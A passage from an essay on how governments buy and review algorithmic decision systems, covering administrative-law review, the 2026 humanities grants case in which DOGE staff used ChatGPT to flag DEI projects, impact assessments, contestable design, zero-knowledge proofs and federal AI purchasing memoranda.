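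That review uses the test from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, which requires a rational connection between the evidence and the agency's choice. Courts have already made similar demands of technical methods. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington sent a decision on carbon monoxide monitors in mines back to the agency, which had considered missed alarms but not false ones. In 2007 the same court faulted the truck safety regulator for not disclosing the method behind its model of driver fatigue.

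A later ruling weakens a third example in the article. In 2005 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the Forest Service because it had not checked a logging model against conditions on the ground. The same court held in 2008 that the service need not always make such checks. Judges may therefore require less testing of a model than Mulligan and Bamberger hope.

An agency cannot meet the *State Farm* standard just by showing how its software works. Computer scientists call a system interpretable when people can see how its inputs relate to its outputs, and explainable when someone can describe its operation in human terms. With an interpretable recidivism tool, people might see that earlier arrests raise a person's score. Someone explaining the tool might add that, in the training data, people with many arrests were more often arrested again. The state would still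 need a reason to rely on arrests when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Mulligan and Bamberger call such a reason a justification, and it has to refer to the evidence and to the purposes of the statute.

Decisions made with machine learning are harder to justify than those made with the software that Citron criticised in 2008. Programmers wrote that software's rules, so a reviewer with access to the code could compare them with the law. A machine learning system derives its own rules from past decisions and their outcomes, and it can match the results of experienced officials without using their reasons. Officials may change their minds when research or circumstances change, but a model's goal and assumptions stay as its designers set them until someone revises them.

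### Where the legal argument is weaker

The APA applies to federal agencies, but most of the article's examples come from states and cities. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, and local police departments bought PredPol. State administrative procedure statutes vary and often do not cover city governments or courts. For these buyers, Mulligan and Bamberger's test is more a model for reform than a ground for a lawsuit. The food stamp case fits the federal statute much better.

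Federal purchases are also hard to challenge in court. A court can review only "final" agency action, which must complete the agency's decision and determine rights or have legal consequences. Signing a contract for software may do neither for the people the software will later assess. Those people must also show that the decision harmed them, which is difficult before the agency uses the system and may be difficult afterwards if they never learn that it did. On finality, Mulligan and Bamberger respond by citing decisions in which courts looked at practical effects. Those decisions help challengers when staff treat a score as controlling, but help less when staff can show that they sometimes depart from it.

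Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic about existing law. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argue that agencies can use machine learning responsibly within current doctrines on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency. They think an agency could usually satisfy a court by disclosing the goal it had set for an algorithm and showing that the algorithm worked well, since judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions.

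Coglianese and Lehr, like Mulligan and Bamberger, rely on existing administrative law and expect an agency to defend the goal it chose. The two pairs differ over how much else it must defend. If good test results are enough, an agency could show that its tool predicts re-arrest accurately and never discuss whether re-arrest was the right thing to predict. Mulligan and Bamberger have the stronger argument here, because accuracy can be measured only against a target that someone has already chosen. Coglianese and Lehr may still be right about what judges will accept.

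### Two disputes in 2026

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal court examined the government's use of a language model. The endowment is a federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon of the Southern District of New York ruled the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026 and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

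The facts come from McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, took over a review of the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short descriptions of the projects into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, and did not define DEI.

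ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts. The government could not point to a case in which Fox had disagreed with a yes and kept the grant. The endowment's acting chairman did not know anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to keep some of the grants, and the two men refused.

McMahon found violations of free speech and equal protection, and held that DOGE had no statutory authority to end the grants. The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications was ChatGPT's doing. She rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Her reasoning supports Mulligan and Bamberger's view that officials remain responsible for policy they carry out through software.

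An earlier ruling in the case is closer to their argument about records. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon held that she could not apply *State Farm* to a file that did not show how anyone had selected the grants, and she ordered the government to complete the file. About 3,700 more documents followed, along with testimony about the prompt. The courts in *Loomis* never had comparable evidence of how COMPAS used gender.

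McMahon's final judgment did not decide the APA claims, because the plaintiffs had won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants. It therefore does not establish that buying or using such software without a policymaking process violates the APA. McMahon also left open whether DOGE counts as an "agency" under the statute, so a body that makes policy with software may fall outside the law Mulligan and Bamberger rely on.

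The case also differs from their usual example because Fox, not a vendor, chose the policy when he asked whether a project related "at all" to an undefined idea. A careful review at purchase would probably not have prevented this, since the same chatbot has many harmless uses. An agency with a general-purpose model can make policy each time an employee writes a prompt.

Ascher (2026) concludes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. The advice is sensible but goes beyond the ruling. Ascher also attributes all of the more than 1,400 cancellations to ChatGPT's answers, but McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had ended solely because of the DEI classification.

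The other dispute, in early 2026, was about the terms of a contract. The Defense Department wanted to be free to use the models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Unlike Wisconsin with COMPAS, the department knew exactly which of the vendor's choices it objected to. Purchasing law did not require either side to explain its position, and the public learned of the disagreement because the two sides failed to agree. If they had settled quietly, they would have decided a question about surveillance and weapons as an ordinary contract term.

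## Making the choices visible, contestable and verifiable

An agency cannot justify the policy choices in a machine learning system until someone finds them, and few agencies employ people who can do so. Mulligan and Bamberger's first remedy is therefore technical expertise. They also want agencies to publish the choices and to buy systems that let staff question the settings after the purchase.

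### A shared pool of experts

By 2019 several public bodies had brought in experts to examine particular systems. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which had to build a tool for predicting reoffending, did its own research and gave its files to the Urban Institute, a research organisation, for an outside evaluation. The national network that allocates donated organs relies on specialist committees and publishes the factors and weights in its formulas.

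New York City tried something broader, setting up a task force to recommend how to review automated decision systems across all its agencies. In April 2019 two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that the city had not yet identified a single system to them. The task force had begun to design cards on which developers and operators would describe a system, but the city made it abandon the project.

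Mulligan and Bamberger consider such efforts helpful but fragmentary, costly and slow. They prefer a central pool of expertise that any federal agency could draw on, and they point to two models from the Obama administration. The US Digital Service, in the White House, recruited engineers and designers for temporary tours of duty. 18F, an office in the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, lent teams to other agencies. Both also wrote guides that agencies could follow on their own. A pool for machine learning would likewise lend specialists and publish standard questions to ask about a system.

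Existing law could supply some of the questions. A lender that uses age in a credit score must validate the scoring system by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, an employer choosing between two tests of about equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact on a protected group. The guidelines also distinguish evidence that a test predicts job performance from evidence that it measures the trait it is meant to measure. A buyer of COMPAS could have used that distinction to question the program's reliance on re-arrest.

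The examples support a central pool less well than Mulligan and Bamberger suggest. The Pennsylvania and organ allocation efforts each covered one subject and used people who knew it, while the task force that struggled had a broad remit. Mulligan and Bamberger suspect that its breadth made it look more threatening or less useful. They point out, however, that people recognised early that organ allocation was both technical and political. Many other agencies are now automating judgments that staff used to make from experience, and have less technical knowledge of their own.

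Neither model still exists in its old form. On 1 March 2025 GSA sent dismissal notices to about 85 employees of 18F, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025). In an email to staff, GSA called the office "non-critical" and cited instructions to cut "non-essential consulting", according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). Former employees told FedScoop that several projects, including work on passport processing, faced an uncertain future.

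An executive order on 20 January 2025 renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and moved it out of OMB to become a separate White House body. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that a temporary organisation inside the service ended on 4 July 2026 but that the order did not end the service. FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures* reports that an official had said in April that the service was hiring and working on agencies' technology strategies.

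Agencies still lack expertise, so the case for sharing it remains. But a president can close or redirect a pool of experts that exists only by executive decision. Central staff can also take over an agency's decisions, as in the humanities grants case, where they overruled the agency's own head. The kind of pool Mulligan and Bamberger want would need a basis in statute, and its staff would have to advise agencies without deciding for them.

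### Impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment applies the idea of a privacy impact assessment to the whole design of a system. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to disclose the model and its limits, the assumptions and default settings, and the training data. They also want agencies to say which design choices were policy judgments and how they made those choices. An agency using a tool that ranks people by risk would state in its assessment which outcome the tool predicts, which alternatives the agency considered, and which errors it was prepared to accept.

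The assessment does not dictate the result, so its value depends on who writes it. Someone who cannot recognise a value judgment in a model will leave it out, however good the form is. Mulligan and Bamberger criticise ordinances in Oakland and Santa Clara, California, for requiring assessments but not new staff to carry them out. They had already seen this danger in the State Department's thin assessment of its electronic passport.

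They want agencies to publish assessments because experts and the public may disagree about which questions are technical. For instance, Northpointe dismissed ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS as an analytical error, saying it ignored the two groups' different base rates. But the dispute was about whether a measure of fairness should account for those rates. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress, would have required companies to assess their systems but not to publish the results.

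Few people will read a technical assessment, so Mulligan and Bamberger also recommend simulations. Google's What-If Tool, for example, lets people switch between measures of fairness and see how a model's results change. 18F had used a similar method when it built a working prototype of a system for reporting federal spending, which the public could comment on. A vendor can obstruct these efforts with a contract that limits testing or keeps even the training manuals secret, so an agency has to secure the right to test before it signs.

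### Contestable design

Staff may use a system for years after the assessment, while the model, the law and the population change. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want contestable design, in which the system shows staff its value-laden settings and lets them challenge its results as they work. HunchLab, a predictive policing program, let each community decide how much more it mattered to prevent a murder than a burglary. Face-matching software could similarly display its confidence threshold and make the police choose it during setup, instead of supplying a default.

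Staff also have to stay attentive. Mulligan and Bamberger describe research on radiologists who read mammograms with software that marked possible cancers. The radiologists examined the marked films closely and caught many of the false alarms. They rarely looked as closely at films the software had classed as normal, so they also missed nearly all the cancers it missed. Finding false alarms also convinced them that the software was overcautious and therefore unlikely to miss a cancer. Research by Mulligan and Daniel Kluttz found that lawyers behaved similarly when they used software to pick out documents for disclosure in lawsuits.

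An agency that puts "a human in the loop" may therefore correct one kind of error but not the other. One countermeasure is to periodically hand the task back to people for a while. In experiments, this made them monitor the automation better afterwards. Another countermeasure is to display the system's confidence level for each result.

Contestable design also brings feedback into the system, because a caseworker who can record a disagreement on the screen gives the designers evidence for revising the model. An appeal, by contrast, corrects a decision outside the software, after it has been made. Mulligan and Bamberger prefer contestable design to explanation alone because an explanation usually conveys one fixed message and gives the user nothing to try out.

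Much of their evidence comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, and they present the design principles as a research agenda. The principles also carry a risk, because if every office can change a threshold, two people in the same circumstances may be treated differently, and a prejudiced official gains another way to act on the prejudice. An agency could reduce that risk by keeping control of the settings and letting staff depart from a result in a single case if they record a reason.

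### A fraud tool from tender to daily use

Suppose an agency that pays housing benefit to 100,000 households wants software to choose which claims to investigate. Under these remedies, it asks the shared pool for a data scientist before it writes the tender. One vendor proposes to train its model on past findings of fraud. The data scientist objects that investigators found most of that fraud in the few districts where they looked for it, so the tender requires bidders to test their models on claims the agency has audited at random.

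The audit suggests that about 2,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent. In the test, the winning model catches 1,000 of the frauds when set to flag 5,000 claims, and 700 at a stricter setting that flags 2,000. The stricter setting misses 300 more frauds but spares 2,700 honest households an investigation. The agency publishes both sets of figures in its impact assessment, invites comments, chooses the stricter setting and gives its reasons.

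Once the tool is in use, a caseworker sees each flag with the model's confidence and the facts that contributed most to the flag. The agency also mixes 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims a year into the caseworkers' queue, without marking them. About 13 of these should be fraudulent if the test figures still hold, and a much higher number would suggest that the model is missing more fraud than the agency expected. The drawback is that caseworkers check nearly 1,000 additional honest households.

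When a caseworker notices that the tool keeps flagging families who share a bank account with a grandparent, she records the objection on the screen. The agency reviews these objections every quarter and publishes any change it makes to the settings. It has spent more on the tool than it would have under an ordinary tender, but it can tell a court or a claimant why the tool works as it does.

### Proving that the agency used the program it adopted

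The agency may still refuse to publish the full program, because dishonest claimants could use it to avoid being flagged. A household under investigation then has to take the agency's word that it ran the same program on everyone. Bamberger wrote about this kind of problem with Ran Canetti, Shafi Goldwasser, Rebecca Wexler and Evan Zimmerman in "Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs" (2022). In what they call a verification dilemma, someone must either give up an opportunity that requires verifying a fact or risk exposing sensitive information to verify it.

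In one of their examples, a firm negotiating a deal may have to show a possible partner its confidential information to prove what it is worth. If the deal fails, the partner can use that information to compete. The firm can sue for breach of confidence, but only after the harm, and litigation is expensive.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard example uses a graph, which is a set of dots with lines, called edges, between some of them. Paula claims to know how to colour every dot red, green or blue so that no edge joins two dots of the same colour. Victor wants to check her claim, but Paula does not want to show him the colouring.

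Paula first swaps the three colours at random, so that all the red dots might become blue, and covers every dot. Victor picks an edge, and Paula uncovers the two dots at its ends. If they have the same colour, he has caught her. If they differ, she covers them, swaps the colours again at random, and lets him pick another edge. Victor learns nothing about the colouring, because he only sees two different colours in a random order, which he could have made up himself.

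If Paula has no valid colouring, at least one edge must join two dots of the same colour, whatever she puts under the covers. In a graph with 10 edges, Victor has at least a 1 in 10 chance of picking a bad edge each time. Paula's chance of passing 100 random checks by cheating is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. Cryptographers replace the covers with codes that hide each colour and prevent Paula from changing it. The method applies widely because they can translate any statement with a short, checkable proof into a colouring problem, though practical systems use faster methods.

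The benefits agency could publish a code that commits it to one program without revealing that program. For each flagged claim, it could then prove that this program, applied to the recorded facts, produced the flag. That would rule out a secret second program for people an official disliked. It would not show that the recorded facts were true, that past findings of fraud were fair training data, or that the agency had chosen the right threshold. In *Loomis*, such a proof might have confirmed that COMPAS scored the defendant as it scored everyone else without answering his objection to the use of gender. The proof cannot replace the impact assessment, in which the agency has to justify the program before publishing the code.

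### The cost of procedure

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that layers of requirements already prevent government from building software that works. In one of her examples, a federal technology framework led the Defense Department to require a data-routing component that was by then obsolete in software for GPS satellites. The developers could not reach the necessary speed with it, and the satellites launched without the update. If each further rule adds similar delays, impact assessments and public comment could keep a useful system from the people it would help.

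Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, contrast Pahlka's position with "Procurement as Policy" and find neither fully tenable. They group Mulligan and Bamberger with critics who consider government automation inherently problematic and would add many layers of accountability. That reading is too harsh, since Mulligan and Bamberger admired 18F's quick, experimental way of working and wanted more of it.

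In the 2019 article, Mulligan and Bamberger respond to the worry about cost by proposing shared guidance and standard questions, so that each agency would not have to start from scratch. They also limit the full process to designs that make policy. They did not reply to Pahlka, whose book came later, but their earlier work suggests an answer. The State Department skipped a proper assessment of its passport chip, and the passport still came out a year late, though one case cannot show that assessments save time on average.

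Bamberger took part in a workshop for the Georgetown proposal and is one of its two co-signers, who support its recommendations overall but not necessarily every idea. Cohen and colleagues blame many of the failures on a legal preference for buying from private firms, which leads agencies to decide whether to build or buy a system before working out what the public needs. They propose that officials first plan for the system's whole life, then revise the plan as they learn.

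Bidders would have to explain how they trained a system, justify any part they cannot explain themselves, and give up trade secrecy claims as far as possible. A public database would record how vendors had behaved under earlier contracts. The government would move technology coordination from OMB, which follows each president's priorities, to a new central hub. The two suggested locations for the hub are GSA and an independent department. The closure of 18F six months later showed that GSA also offers little protection from changing presidential priorities. An independent department would be safer but much harder to get through Congress.

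Login.gov, GSA's online identity-checking service, shows how hard it is to decide which procedures to cut. Its developers left out facial recognition over concerns about accuracy and fairness, although a federal standard called for a biometric or physical comparison. GSA's inspector general then reported that the service did not comply, and GSA began to offer agencies commercial facial recognition. Cohen and colleagues would have let the developers depart from the standard if they documented their reasons. But the inspector general had also found that GSA misled its customers about compliance, which came to light only through a formal check.

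### How cities buy AI

All these proposals assume that an agency makes a recognisable purchase. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from information technology or innovation departments. They found interviewees through their own professional contacts and those contacts' referrals, and compared the interviews with the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies. The sample leans towards large cities and leaves out vendors and residents, so it cannot show how common each practice is nationally.

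Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. They bought it under rules written for all goods and services, and those rules exempt many purchases from review. Employees can often buy a cheap tool with a government purchasing card, without a competitive tender. Cities also acquire AI through donations and university partnerships, staff use free chatbots, and vendors add AI features to products already under contract, sometimes without telling anyone. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, cite New Orleans, where the police used predictive software donated by Palantir. Because the city paid nothing for it, the software avoided the usual checks, and key officials and council members did not know about it.

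Many of the employees considered formal tenders slow and cumbersome, so a city that adds an impact assessment only to its tenders may push more staff towards the other routes. Mulligan and Bamberger's legal test can still cover tools acquired through those routes, because it depends on whether a design makes policy, not on what the agency paid. Their remedies would need the same trigger. A city could require a review before staff use any tool, even a free one, to make decisions about residents.

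Some cities already send every software acquisition through a central technology office, which makes such a review practical. Others let the police, fire and school departments manage their own systems, so they would have to train each department or reorganise. Even a good reviewer may get little from a vendor. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors know far more about their products than cities do, and that cities struggle to ask more of them. A shared pool of experts could help narrow the knowledge gap, but a small city gains bargaining power only by buying jointly with others.

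### Federal purchasing rules

In 2024 OMB issued one memorandum on how federal agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The new memoranda favour speed and competition but keep several safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place.

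An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, its data and its likely effects. It must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal. The purchasing memorandum directs agencies to involve technical, legal and privacy staff and to guard against dependence on one vendor. A third memorandum, issued in December 2025, requires contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for language models, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

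These rules share much with the 2019 proposals, especially the assessment and the attention to staff. Mulligan was working in the White House science and technology office when the 2024 memoranda appeared, but this does not show that the article influenced them. The rules also require less than the article proposed in two respects. Agencies must publish lists of their AI uses but not their assessments, so the public may learn that an agency uses a fraud tool but not why it chose the tool's threshold. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard.

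The purchasing memorandum also uses a statutory definition that excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so agencies don't have to review every office program. But vendors now build general-purpose models into ordinary office software, and an employee can use one to sort grants or benefit claims. The memorandum on use can still apply, but only if someone recognises the use as high-impact.
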